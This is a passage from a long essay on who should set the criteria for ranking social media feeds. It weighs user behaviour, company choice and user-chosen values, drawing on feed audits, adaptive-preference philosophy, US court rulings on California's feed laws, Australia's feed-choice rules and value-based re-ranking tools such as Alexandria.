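The most direct test so far is the audit by Milli and colleagues, who recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had selected for each person and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each one came from. Among other things, they said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one (yes, indifferent or no). Some people took part more than once, for a total of 1,730 completed surveys (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023 preprint).

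The table gives the differences between the engagement-based and chronological feeds in standard deviations, which measure how much chronological feeds varied from person to person. If that variation follows a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 moves a feed from the 50th percentile to about the 68th, and a difference of 0.06 moves it to about the 52nd.

| Outcome | Engagement-based feed compared with chronological feed |
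|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' view of their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Among political tweets alone, the difference in authors' anger reached 0.75.

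Overall, users said they slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm picked, which is mild support for revealed preference. For political tweets, which were the angriest, they said they preferred the chronological feed, even though Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm kept people on the platform for longer.

The next part of the audit gives some reason to doubt that people were merely giving respectable answers because they didn't want to admit to enjoying a fight. The researchers built each person a third feed from the ten tweets that person had rated highest, out of about twenty, breaking ties at random. Compared with the engagement-based feed, it had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisanship and hostility. But nearly all the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents, and nearly all the drop in hostility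 came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, although people trying to look high-minded would presumably have rated those poorly too.

The main drawback Milli and colleagues report is that ranking by what people say they want could give them more of what they already believe. They contrast their result with work on Facebook by Agan and others, in which ranking by stated preference *reduced* people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. They suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. Ranking by stated preference also did not significantly change how readers felt about either side, compared with the engagement-based feed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and did not tilt further towards the reader's own side.

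The re-ranking was exploratory and used only about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen. Civil tweets from political opponents may have been rare in that pool. Participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56% versus 43%). The study measured reactions to single tweets, so it can't show whether any change in feeling lasted.

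### Some clicks are better evidence than others

A chronological feed contains only accounts the user follows, so part of the gap that Milli and colleagues found may come from strangers' posts. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by looking only at posts from followed accounts. In September and October 2024 they surveyed 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and had a language model identify which of these each post expressed. They scored how well each user's ranking of the values matched the values in the posts, from −1 (a complete reversal) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).

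The accounts people chose to follow matched their values moderately well, with a score of 0.30. The posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts scored −0.15. The score was lower for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican score was slightly positive.

The researchers also recorded what participants did over the next 24 hours:

| Response | Match with own values, Democrats | Match with own values, Republicans |
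|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Reposts and likes matched people's stated values fairly well, but replies hardly matched them at all, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Yet X's 2023 formula weighted replies far more heavily than likes. Because different kinds of behaviour can signal different things, a platform that claims to follow its users' choices still has to decide which choices count.

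The figures for replies rest on little data. The analysis covered 961 responses by 149 people, and only 6.8% of those responses (about 65) were replies. General values are also an imperfect measure, since someone who cares about kindness may have good reason to read about cruelty. Epstein warns that a feed ranked by stated values might do little more than echo personal tastes (Stanford University, 2026).

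Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that systems rewarded for accurate prediction tend to rely on quick, emotional reactions more than considered judgments. The quick reactions are easier to predict because they are more frequent and more alike from one person to the next. This is an argument rather than a measured result, but if it is right, collecting more clicks would not solve the problem, because most of the extra clicks would also be quick reactions.

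### Wants that exclusion has shaped

Surveys can show that people are acting against what they want on reflection, but surveys are much less useful when people have come to want only what they could get.

The philosopher Jon Elster discussed this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983; online edition 2016). In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. His lack of interest can hardly justify keeping the grapes from him, because he thinks them sour only because he was sure he couldn't have them. Yet if all that matters is satisfying wants, keeping them from him does no harm. Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that change unconsciously to relieve the discomfort of wanting something out of reach, and distinguished them from wants that change because a person has learned more.

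The economist Amartya Sen, in a passage quoted by Ingrid Robeyns in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, observes that when welfare is measured by happiness or satisfied desire, a hungry, sick and homeless person may still score high after learning to have "realistic" desires. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln in India where women got less pay for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. Jayamma did not complain, because she knew that was how things were. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum also met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. They had not thought of themselves as malnourished or of their conditions as unhealthy. After a government awareness programme, they began to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

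A system that learns from clicks could perpetuate past exclusion. Suppose a woman grows up in a town where the engineering firms have never hired women. By the age of twenty, she sincerely says that engineering bores her. She scrolls past an advert for an apprenticeship, and the model learns to show her something else. The model is right that she isn't interested, and she would say the same in a survey. But the firms' past exclusion of women helped to form her preference, so it is a poor reason to keep leaving her out.

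She also wouldn't have clicked if she had never seen the advert, or had skipped it because she expected a rejection. Showing her the advert would help in the first case, and changing how the firm hires would help in the second, but neither is likely to work quickly on someone who has stopped wanting the job.

It is uncertain how common such adaptation is. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of people born in Britain in 1970, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education chose to do so. But she also cites David Clark, who found only limited support for the adaptation argument in research on development, and neither he nor Burchardt studied clicks.

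### The charge of paternalism

Critics reply that overriding people's preferences for their own good is paternalistic. Nussbaum raises this objection against her own position, asking who feminists are to tell real women what is good for them.

There are good reasons to take seriously the idea of letting users' behaviour set the criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes Uma Narayan's example of the Sufi Pirzadi women in India, who live in relative seclusion and wear veils in public. They know that this limits their education and movement, but they also value the modesty and social standing it signifies. Narayan objects to treating such women as dupes. Serene Khader, whose book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* Robeyns reviews in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, wants us to see oppressed people as agents who choose reasonably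 among limited options. Outsiders easily misjudge these choices. In Robeyns's summary of Khader, they may mistake an outside constraint for a state of mind, overlook a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture.

Platforms are particularly at risk of making these mistakes because a ranking system usually has only a log of behaviour, whereas Khader and Robeyns recommend talking with the people concerned. Statistics can show that aspirations differ by class or gender, but as Robeyns says, they won't always allow anyone to remove the effects of injustice from the data. For example, a woman who skips an engineering advert may simply prefer nursing.

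The charge of paternalism is much stronger against some interventions than others. Hiding the nursing adverts she clicks on because a designer has decided she ought to want engineering would be paternalistic. Showing her an engineering advert now and then is much less so, because she can ignore it. Nussbaum similarly argues that politics should secure people's ability to do certain things, not make them do those things. Terlazzo, in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, likewise judges the options a person had, not the preference she ended up with. Even an extra advert displaces something else, but leaving it out also affects what she sees, so a platform can't avoid influencing her options by deferring to her clicks.

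Giving people less of something they say they don't want, as with the political tweets in the audit, is not paternalistic either, because it puts the users' own judgment ahead of their clicks.

We think the objection from adaptive preferences succeeds only against the claim that a group's low click rate is enough to justify showing it fewer opportunities. It doesn't justify designers in replacing people's tastes with better ones, and it has little force for most of what a feed contains. On Khader's definition, an adaptive preference must be at odds with a person's basic flourishing, have formed in conditions that were bad for that flourishing, and be one we don't think the person would have formed in better conditions. A taste for wrestling videos clearly doesn't meet this definition, though a settled lack of interest in every well-paid trade might.

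### How to tell whether a signal tracks what people value

A platform could check its signals in several ways. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing engagement with satisfaction surveys. If the changes that raise one tend to lower the other, the platform should rely less on engagement. It could also ask how satisfied people were after visits of different lengths. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, when impulse tends to outlast interest (*p* is greater than *q*), visits beyond a certain length bring less benefit the longer they go on. Or it could ask people how long they had meant to stay. With the "very gripping" feed in the table, they would say they had meant to view five items, but they actually viewed nine. But reducing that gap to zero would be a poor goal in itself, because people who never open the app have no gap.

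Some tests don't require a survey. If fewer people visit but visitors stay longer, the feed is probably becoming more gripping, not more useful. If many users leave as soon as the platform suggests a break, they were probably staying out of habit. The same is probably true if more and more users turn on such breaks themselves.

These checks should be run separately for each type of response and each type of content, because a repost may be good evidence where a reply is not, and a signal that works for music may fail for politics. There are too few survey answers to rank every post directly, but Milli and colleagues report that many platforms already train models to predict them. They also report that experts from seven platforms agreed that using such surveys in ranking can improve user retention.

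None of these tests would detect an adaptive preference, because what people want on reflection may have adapted too. Detecting one requires changing people's options first. Nussbaum's best evidence about the women in Andhra Pradesh is that they would not choose to go back after living with the improvements. The equivalent for job adverts would be to show women apprenticeships they had rarely seen advertised, at firms that really do hire women, for long enough that they could hear from others who had taken the jobs. If they still weren't interested, their clicks would be much better evidence of what they want.

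## Letting companies set the criteria

Users' behaviour alone can't set the criteria, because someone still has to decide which behaviour counts and how much. On the second view, the company that runs the service should decide.

### The case for company choice

No ranking is neutral. Even a chronological feed favours people who post often. Stray and colleagues note that most AI systems optimise some set of metrics, and that specifying the right objective is a well-known challenge. Companies are well placed to specify it because they can try a new weight on a small share of users, compare the results with everyone else's and quickly reverse the change if it goes wrong. A legislature can't experiment this way, and few users want to adjust thirty weights themselves.

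Companies that choose bad criteria should also lose business to competitors. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes Spotify's recommender as essentially a two-sided market. It has to match listeners with artists in a way that satisfies both, or neither group will stay. This works without anyone outside the company defining a good recommendation, and rival services can offer different definitions to different people.

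The argument from editorial freedom is more about the state than the market. Other people may write most of a newspaper's opinion page, but the page still expresses the editor's judgment about which pieces to print and where. The US Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) applies similar reasoning to the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube. If officials set the criteria instead, they could promote views they like and bury the rest on every platform at once. On this argument, a company has the right to set its own criteria even if it chooses badly, just as a newspaper doesn't have to be fair.

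These arguments conflict. The editorial argument is strongest when a company has its own views about what deserves attention. The argument from competition works best when a company simply gives customers what they want, and the more it does that, the less it resembles an editor.

### How companies already choose

Companies already make these choices routinely. Stray and colleagues call the usual method "values engineering". Employees first choose and define a kind of content to show more or less of. They then collect labelled examples and train a classifier, a model that estimates whether a new item belongs to the category. Finally, they adjust the recommender accordingly.

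The first recommenders often ranked items by predicted clicks, which rewarded attention-grabbing titles whether or not the content was good. In early efforts to reduce this clickbait, Yahoo and Facebook measured how long people spent on a page before coming back, and Facebook also compared clicks with shares. These simple measures missed a lot of clickbait, so Facebook and the news app Flipboard trained classifiers on items that people had labelled as clickbait.

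Suppose a platform multiplies each item's score by one minus half its estimated probability of being clickbait. An item with a score of 0.30 and a probability of 80% falls to 0.18. A plainer item with a score of 0.20 and a probability of 10% falls only to 0.19, so it now ranks first. The ranking depends on the company's definition of clickbait, the labellers' judgment and the size of the penalty.

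Companies use the same method to promote things they value. Spotify has defined a "fair" playlist as one that includes artists at different levels of popularity, and Twitter tested a model of toxic language as part of a measure of healthy conversation. Stray and colleagues criticize the practice because companies tend to fix one problem at a time, often after it has spread, and a fix can cause another problem. For example, ranking by time spent instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but make an app more addictive. Designers also notice the problems that affect them and their friends, which gives their own moral views extra weight, and they have seldom involved users.

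Facebook made the best-known change of this kind. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", and said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Stray and colleagues describe the new goal as an explicit proxy for well-being. Documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021 showed that Facebook weighted a like at 1 point, an emoji reaction or a simple reshare at 5, and a substantial comment at 30.

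With those weights, a post expected to draw 200 likes scores 200. A post expected to draw 20 likes, 10 angry emojis and 5 substantial comments scores 220 and ranks higher. Facebook later revised the weights several times. Its researchers found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and in September 2020 the company cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero. That change would bring the second post down to 170, below the first. According to the leaked documents, people then saw less misinformation and were as active on Facebook as before. The company corrected its own mistake, but it took more than two years, and the public learned the weights only because of a leak.

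### Whose message is a feed?

In the United States, the editorial argument has become a question for the courts. The First Amendment to the Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, so a company that invokes its own speech rights against a law on feeds has to show that the feed is, at least in part, its own expression. (The European Union already regulates recommender systems directly.)

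*Moody* concerned laws that Florida and Texas passed in 2021 to limit how large platforms moderate posts. Texas barred platforms from removing, demoting or labelling a post because of its viewpoint, and its governor said the companies were silencing conservatives. The US Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But a majority also explained why Texas was likely to lose over the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube.

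Both companies publish standards on the content they disfavour, such as hate speech and misinformation about vaccines, and they remove posts that violate those standards or rank them lower. In one quarter of 2021, Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech from its News Feed. The majority concluded that such choices are expressive, even though the companies accept most of what people post. It also concluded that a state may not override these choices to get a mix of views it considers more balanced.

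In a footnote to the majority opinion, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the decision did not deal with feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online, with no independent standards for content. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the opinion, wrote that if people at a company decide to remove posts promoting a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects that choice. If an algorithm just shows each user posts like those they engaged with before, she said, the answer might be different. She raised a similar doubt about owners who have an AI tool remove "hateful" posts without defining the word themselves.

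That left courts to decide whether a feed built from users' behaviour expresses the company's values, the users' values or no message at all.

### California's limits on feeds for minors

A 2024 California law, SB 976, made this a practical dispute. It bars platforms from giving users they know to be minors a feed selected using information about them or their devices, unless a parent consents. Minors can still see posts from creators they have expressly asked for. The law's definition would also allow a feed that editors pick and that is the same for every reader. California restricts how platforms select posts but, unlike Texas, doesn't tell them which views to carry.

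NetChoice, a trade association that includes Google and Meta, challenged the law first. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Ryan Nelson (2025) wrote for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, that algorithms fall on a spectrum. Some promote a platform's own message, much as a human editor would. Others reflect users' revealed preferences back to them and are probably not expressive. Judges have to examine each algorithm to place it on that spectrum, so the companies needed to take part in the case themselves. The court left the feed limits in place but blocked a rule that hid the number of likes from minors.

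Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately, and Meta (2025) argued that its "expressive choices" affect all its feeds. On August 5, 2026, the federal judge Edward Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, refused to block the limits. He reduced each company's supposed message to roughly "we think you will find this content interesting", and found that even this came from a prediction about the user, not a judgment about the content. That made the feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. The companies' reply that their employees had chosen engagement as the goal did not persuade him. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports his example of a platform that recommends cat videos because an algorithm predicts that someone will watch them, not because its board thinks cats are good. A decision to ban posts about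 self-harm, by contrast, is a value judgment.

The mirror is a poor description of how feeds work, because the company's choice of weights also shapes what users see.

But a choice can reflect values without expressing a message. A supermarket that puts sweets by the till has put sales ahead of children's teeth, but few people would call that speech. So a flaw in Davila's metaphor doesn't make his conclusion false.

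In *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Calvert (2026) called Davila's ruling a blow to the platforms' rights and to minors' ability to view lawful content efficiently. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that later in August, Davila refused to block the limits during the companies' appeal because the companies had not shown that complying would do them irreparable harm. Meta told the Ninth Circuit that without prompt relief it would have to "fundamentally transform its services", according to MediaPost's *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions* (2026).

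Two outside briefs from September 2026 defend recommendations. According to MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts* (2026), a group of law professors, including the dean of Berkeley's law school, argued that the First Amendment protects judgments about whether messages fit together in a compilation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and two other organisations emphasised teenagers' own rights. Mackey (2026), in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, argues that the law keeps young people from using the internet to its full potential. This argument could succeed even if Davila is right about the companies, because a reader's right to a book doesn't depend on what the bookseller meant by recommending it. But an argument based on teenagers' rights gives the companies no special claim to set the criteria.

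California responded in October that personalised feeds are addictive and harm children in many ways, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). The appeal was still before the Ninth Circuit at the time.

By then the state had passed a second law, AB 1709, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban* that the law bans personalised feeds and autoplay for users under 16, with fines of up to $50,000 for each affected child. Meta sued on November 4. Google and TikTok filed similar complaints, according to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*.

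All three companies rely on both the First Amendment and Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally shields platforms from liability for publishing other people's content but not for their own speech. They describe a feed as their own expression when they invoke the First Amendment and as other people's content when they invoke Section 230. The two positions can be consistent, since an anthology's editor can claim the selection as their own without having written the poems. But the strategy is risky. AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* warns that some judges see *Moody* as a way to remove Section 230 protection from personalised feeds.

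### Advertising, exit and ownership

If the companies win on free-speech grounds, they will have shown that the state may not impose these limits on them, but not that they choose their criteria well.

Most large platforms earn their money from advertisers, who pay for attention, so a company can profit when people stay longer than they meant to. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that supports SB 976, says leaks and whistleblowers showed that companies knew engagement-maximising features were profitable but bad for users, especially children. In its *NetChoice v. Wilson* (2026) brief, EPIC accepts that content moderation can be expressive but denies that profiling users to maximise revenue is protected editorial discretion.

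Companies can reply that newspapers also sell advertising, sometimes by running lurid headlines, and keep their editorial freedom. They can also say that a feed people hate is bad for business, and that Facebook stopped rewarding angry reactions without losing activity. That is reassuring only when helping users doesn't reduce the company's profits. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the feed that holds people longest can be worth nothing to them. Competition offers even less protection in the advert auction, where the advertiser is the customer and a woman who never saw a job advert doesn't know she has a reason to complain.

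Leaving a platform is also harder when friends stay behind. Suppose a user has 100 friends on one platform, values contact with each at 1 point and would value better ranking at 20. A rival has the better ranking but only five of her friends, so it is worth 25 points to her, while the old platform is worth 100. She stays, even though the rival would be worth 120 if all her friends moved with her. Such network effects can let a platform keep users who would all prefer another platform's criteria.

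Network effects have not stopped new services from growing. TikTok told Davila's court that it had more than 170 million monthly users in the United States, and people can use several apps at once. Recommendations may have weakened these effects, because people don't need friends on a service to watch strangers' videos. But companies competing for users' time may settle on similar criteria. YouTube, Instagram and TikTok all now offer short videos and feeds based on what the user watched before. Legal action can also change criteria. Rijo notes that many of the limits for teenagers that Meta presents as better than AB 1709 also appear in its August 2026 settlement with California.

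Finally, a single owner can change the criteria for millions of people without asking them. Elon Musk controls X, which in 2023 multiplied the scores it gave to paying accounts. Researchers have studied the political effects of X's feed, but the objection holds even if these effects are small, because users would have had little power to prevent large ones.

The Supreme Court considered a similar worry in 1974, in a case about a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticised. The justices spent six pages on the argument that a few media owners had too much influence and expressed some sympathy with it, but still ruled against the law. The majority in *Moody* repeated the reasoning that it would be worse for the government to decide when speech is unbalanced, and force speakers to correct it, than to leave the private market in ideas as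 it is, however imperfect.

This is a good reason not to let officials rank posts by viewpoint, but a much weaker reason to leave an owner's power untouched. The US Supreme Court majority also wrote that governments may protect access to many sources of information by enforcing competition law. It noted that the Court had upheld rules requiring cable operators to carry local television stations because the rules aimed to keep local broadcasting alive, not to change the balance of opinion. Rules that made it easier to leave a platform, or to use another company's ranking on it, might be defensible on similar grounds, and they would not require officials to choose the ranking criteria.

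## Letting each user or community choose the criteria

A platform can build a different list for each person with little extra effort, unlike a newspaper, which prints one front page for all its readers. On the third view, people should use this flexibility to choose their own criteria, individually or as a community, instead of leaving the platform to infer them from clicks.

### The argument from pluralism

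Every ranking trades some values against others. A feed with more campaign news has less room for jokes, and a feed that favours tradition will often push down posts about breaking with it. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that genuine values can conflict like this, with no common scale for weighing them. John Rawls held that people who reason carefully and in good faith will go on disagreeing about how to live, which he called reasonable pluralism. So two people can want different mixes of caring and ambition in their feeds and neither be mistaken, and neither has good grounds for imposing their mix on the other.

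In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) give the example of people who want false stories kept out of their feeds entirely and others who want to see the ones their friends and relatives are reading, so that they can discuss the stories with them. Any single rule on misinformation will fail one of these groups.

Disagreement alone doesn't prove that each person should choose, though. Reasonable people also disagree about speed limits, but a town still sets one limit because drivers share the road. The pluralist argument works to the extent that a feed mostly affects the person who uses it rather than other people.

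### Ranking by stated values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built a system that reorders a person's X feed by the values they say they want to see. It uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which Epstein and colleagues also used to compare feeds with their readers' values. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle where neighbouring values, such as caring and concern for all people, share a motive, and opposite values, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict.

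The system has three steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads each post along with definitions of the 19 values and two examples that the researchers scored by hand. It scores the post on every value, from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 6 (strongly expressed).
2. The user sets a weight for each value, from −1 (show me less) through 0 (ignore) to 1 (show me more).
3. The software multiplies each score by the user's weight for that value, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. Tied posts stay in X's order.

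Suppose one person posts a request for food bank volunteers, and another posts that they have won a business award. The model scores the food bank post 5 for caring and 1 for achievement, and the award post 1 for caring and 6 for achievement. Maya gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of 0.25, while Leo gives caring 0.25 and achievement 1.

| | Maya's score | Leo's score |
|---|---|---|
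| Food bank post | 5 × 1 + 1 × 0.25 = 5.25 | 5 × 0.25 + 1 × 1 = 2.25 |
| Award post | 1 × 1 + 6 × 0.25 = 2.50 | 1 × 0.25 + 6 × 1 = 6.25 |

Maya sees the food bank first and Leo sees the award first. The arithmetic is the same as in X's feed score, but it uses values instead of predicted responses, and the user sets the weights.

The formula itself also affects the ranking. Because it adds the scores together, a post that expresses several values has an advantage over a plain photo of lunch. A post scores 0 for a value if it either doesn't express that value or contradicts it. A cruel post and a weather report therefore both score 0 for caring, so Maya can't push the cruel post below the weather report by asking for more caring.

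### Recognising the feed you asked for

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues then tested whether people could tell that their choices had any effect. In the first experiment, 141 Americans completed a 57-question survey about their values. For each trial, the researchers took up to about 270 posts from the person's own X feed and made two unlabelled lists of twenty. One list followed X's order, and the other ranked the posts by a single value the person had rated highly. Participants identified the value-ranked list in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The rate was 89.7% for caring but only 47.1% for "interpersonal conformity" (avoiding upsetting other people).

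In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Depending on their group, they could move between one and five sliders, or all 19. People who moved one slider recognised their feed in 72.6% of trials, and people who moved more than one did so in 61.5%. If people either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in about 45% of trials with one slider and 23% with several.

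The researchers' main test found no significant steady decline in recognition as people moved more sliders. Recognition did drop significantly between one slider and several, but that result came from an exploratory analysis. The drop is still a problem for this approach because few people care about only one value. Someone with 19 sliders has the most control in theory, but may struggle to tell whether the system is following their instructions.

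The value-ranked feeds differed from X's. For the 47 people who had all 19 sliders, the researchers compared 188 re-ranked feeds with X's order using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. It averaged 0.06, so only about 53 of every 100 pairs of posts were in the same order in both feeds.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. The near-zero correlation can't establish this alone, since shuffling the posts at random would also produce one. Other results support the conclusion better. The sliders people chose had an average correlation of 0.39 with their survey answers. Pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in X's feeds, while values concerned with other people's welfare were much more prominent in the re-ranked feeds.

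The experiments lasted one session and measured recognition, so they don't show whether people would be happier with these feeds after a month.

### A library of 78 values

Nineteen values may be too few, or the wrong ones. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) started with 145 values from six existing lists, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs and a set of community values from Reddit. They removed those that a model could not identify in a single post or that were too subjective, which left 111. They then merged values that tended to appear in the same posts. The resulting library has 78 values, ranging from "Equality" and "Wisdom" to "Adding humor" and "Spam, Reposts, Bots".

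Alexandria is a browser extension that applies this library to X. It collects about 70 posts from the user's feed, has a language model rate each one from 0 to 2 on the values the user has chosen, and reorders them by a weighted sum of the ratings in five to ten seconds. In interviews, 12 people tried one of the six original lists and then the full library, and 10 of them preferred the library. One participant noticed a lot of political content after the first re-ranking, worked out which values might be causing it and changed the settings.

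A larger experiment gave 44 people the full library and 213 people one of the original lists. Both groups had ten minutes to adjust their feeds. Choices in the full-library group varied widely. 61.5% of the values were each used by fewer than half the group, but even the least popular value was used by 31.8%. This fits the pluralist claim that no short list will suit everybody.

Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the library lets people express themselves more precisely. The average weight on "Equality" was 0.50 among people with a short list but 0.07 among those with the full library of 78 options, perhaps because they chose more specific values such as "Tolerance". But people with the full library may also have paid less attention to each option.

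The library of 78 values has gaps. When the researchers asked people with the short lists what was missing, 55 of the 84 values they named had a counterpart in the library, but others, such as wealth and queerness, did not. Users also can't ask for diversity of content, because the method excludes values that only a whole feed, not a single post, can have.

### Choosing a provider

Most people would rather choose a ranking someone else has made than set dozens of weights. Middleware is software from an outside provider that ranks or filters a platform's posts for its users. A Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed it in 2020 as a way to reduce the power of large platforms. A newspaper, a church or a group of doctors could offer a ranking, and users could switch between rankings without losing touch with anyone. With middleware, the user in the earlier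 example who stays on a platform for her 100 friends would get both her friends and the better ranking, for the full 120 points.

Bluesky, a social network built on an open protocol, already works partly like this. Anyone can write a program that selects and orders posts, and Bluesky's app displays the result as a custom feed that other people can subscribe to. According to Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, tools such as Skyfeed and Graze let users create these feeds. A birdwatching group, for instance, could run a feed that favours careful sightings over dramatic photographs.

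Mastodon leaves more of the choice to communities. Users join one of many servers, each with its own curation and moderation policies. This saves users effort, but members of a community can disagree just as users of a platform do. Whoever runs the server has the final say, though members can move to another server.

Adding middleware to a closed platform is harder. Alexandria can reorder the posts that X has selected for the user, but it can't add posts that X's engagement ranking left out. It also works only in a web browser, because the large platforms' mobile apps generally don't allow such changes. It sends posts to another company's language model, which would raise privacy problems if the posts came from friends' private accounts.

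### Legal rights to another feed

Governments can require platforms to offer a choice. People in the European Union already have a legal right to opt out of personalised recommendations, as Information Age's *'Digital duty of care' to let Aussies opt out* (2026) notes. The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means automatically analysing personal data to predict things such as someone's interests.

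The EU rule lets people refuse one set of criteria but not choose others. A platform can comply by listing posts in time order or by showing what is popular in the user's country, which would serve people with unusual tastes poorly.

Australia has gone further on defaults. *My Feed, My Way*, announced by Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells on September 8, 2026, proposed that platforms notify new and existing users and ask them to choose a default feed. Users over 16 could choose either personalised recommendations or posts from the friends and creators they follow, and the choice would last. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that a service with an ordinary "Following" tab can still return people to recommendations every time they open the app.

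Parliament passed the wider bill, the Digital Duty of Care Act, on November 25, by 97 votes to 43 in the lower house and 36 to 23 in the Senate. Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, called it a "blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*). The maximum fine for breaching the duty is the greater of A$109.2 million and 5% of worldwide turnover. *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) reports that users can also sue platforms.

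Platforms do not yet have to offer the feed choice. The Act lets the minister decide which services must offer it and how the controls should work, and the government was still consulting on those rules in late November. The Nightly's *Social media laws* described the alternative in the draft as a chronological feed, but GeekRadar notes that the government's description does not specify how a platform orders posts from followed accounts.

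Epstein and colleagues found the mismatch with users' values on X in the ranking of followed accounts. If platforms can still rank followed accounts by engagement, Australians who choose that option could have the same problem.

### Defaults

The right to choose may change little if most people never use it. Suppose 15% of users will always pick recommendations, 15% will always pick followed accounts, and 70% will keep whatever the app shows first. Then 85% of users get recommendations if those are the default, but only 15% do if followed accounts are the default. The users' preferences are the same in both cases, so whoever sets the default has decided for most of them.

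The main dispute over the Australian draft was whether recommendations should be off unless a user turned them on. Most experts wanted this, according to Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*. The Greens also backed such a rule, according to Wilkes (2026), in *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*. In The Nightly's *Anika Wells’ social media algorithm laws questioned*, Caitlin McGrane, a social media researcher at RMIT University, compares the pop-up to cookie notices, which she says annoy people and give an "illusion of control". The government replied that its plan was a "neutral choice", neither opt-in nor opt-out, according to FBC News' *Choice, not censorship* (2026).

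Requiring people to answer a question avoids the problem of a preset default, and people have more reason to stop and think about an app they open every day than about a website they will visit once. But no question is perfectly neutral, because its wording and the order of the buttons can influence the answer. Alexandria, which greeted new users with five suggested values, may be an example. One of the five, "Knowledge, Informativeness", became the most used value in the library, used by 88.6% of participants. It might have been popular anyway, but Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that such design choices can affect what people select.

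The value-ranking experiments don't show how many people would use these controls unprompted, because the researchers paid participants and told them to adjust their feeds. Kolluri and colleagues leave open whether people would drift back to engagement ranking over time. One of their interviewees described trying to stick to followed accounts but often ending up on the recommended page, which could be "a time drain". The interviewee may really prefer the recommended page, or the choice may come from what Kleinberg and colleagues call the impulsive self, in which case a default that lasts would help.

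Defenders of user choice can also say that settings greatly help the people who care about them without harming those who ignore them. That is true, but the company or the government still chooses the criteria for those who ignore the settings. Defenders of user choice therefore also need to explain who sets the default.

### The labeller's values

Maya can choose how much caring counts, but a language model rates how caring each post is. If it had given the food bank post 2 for caring instead of 5, that post would have scored 2.25 for her and dropped below the award post, and she would probably not have known why.

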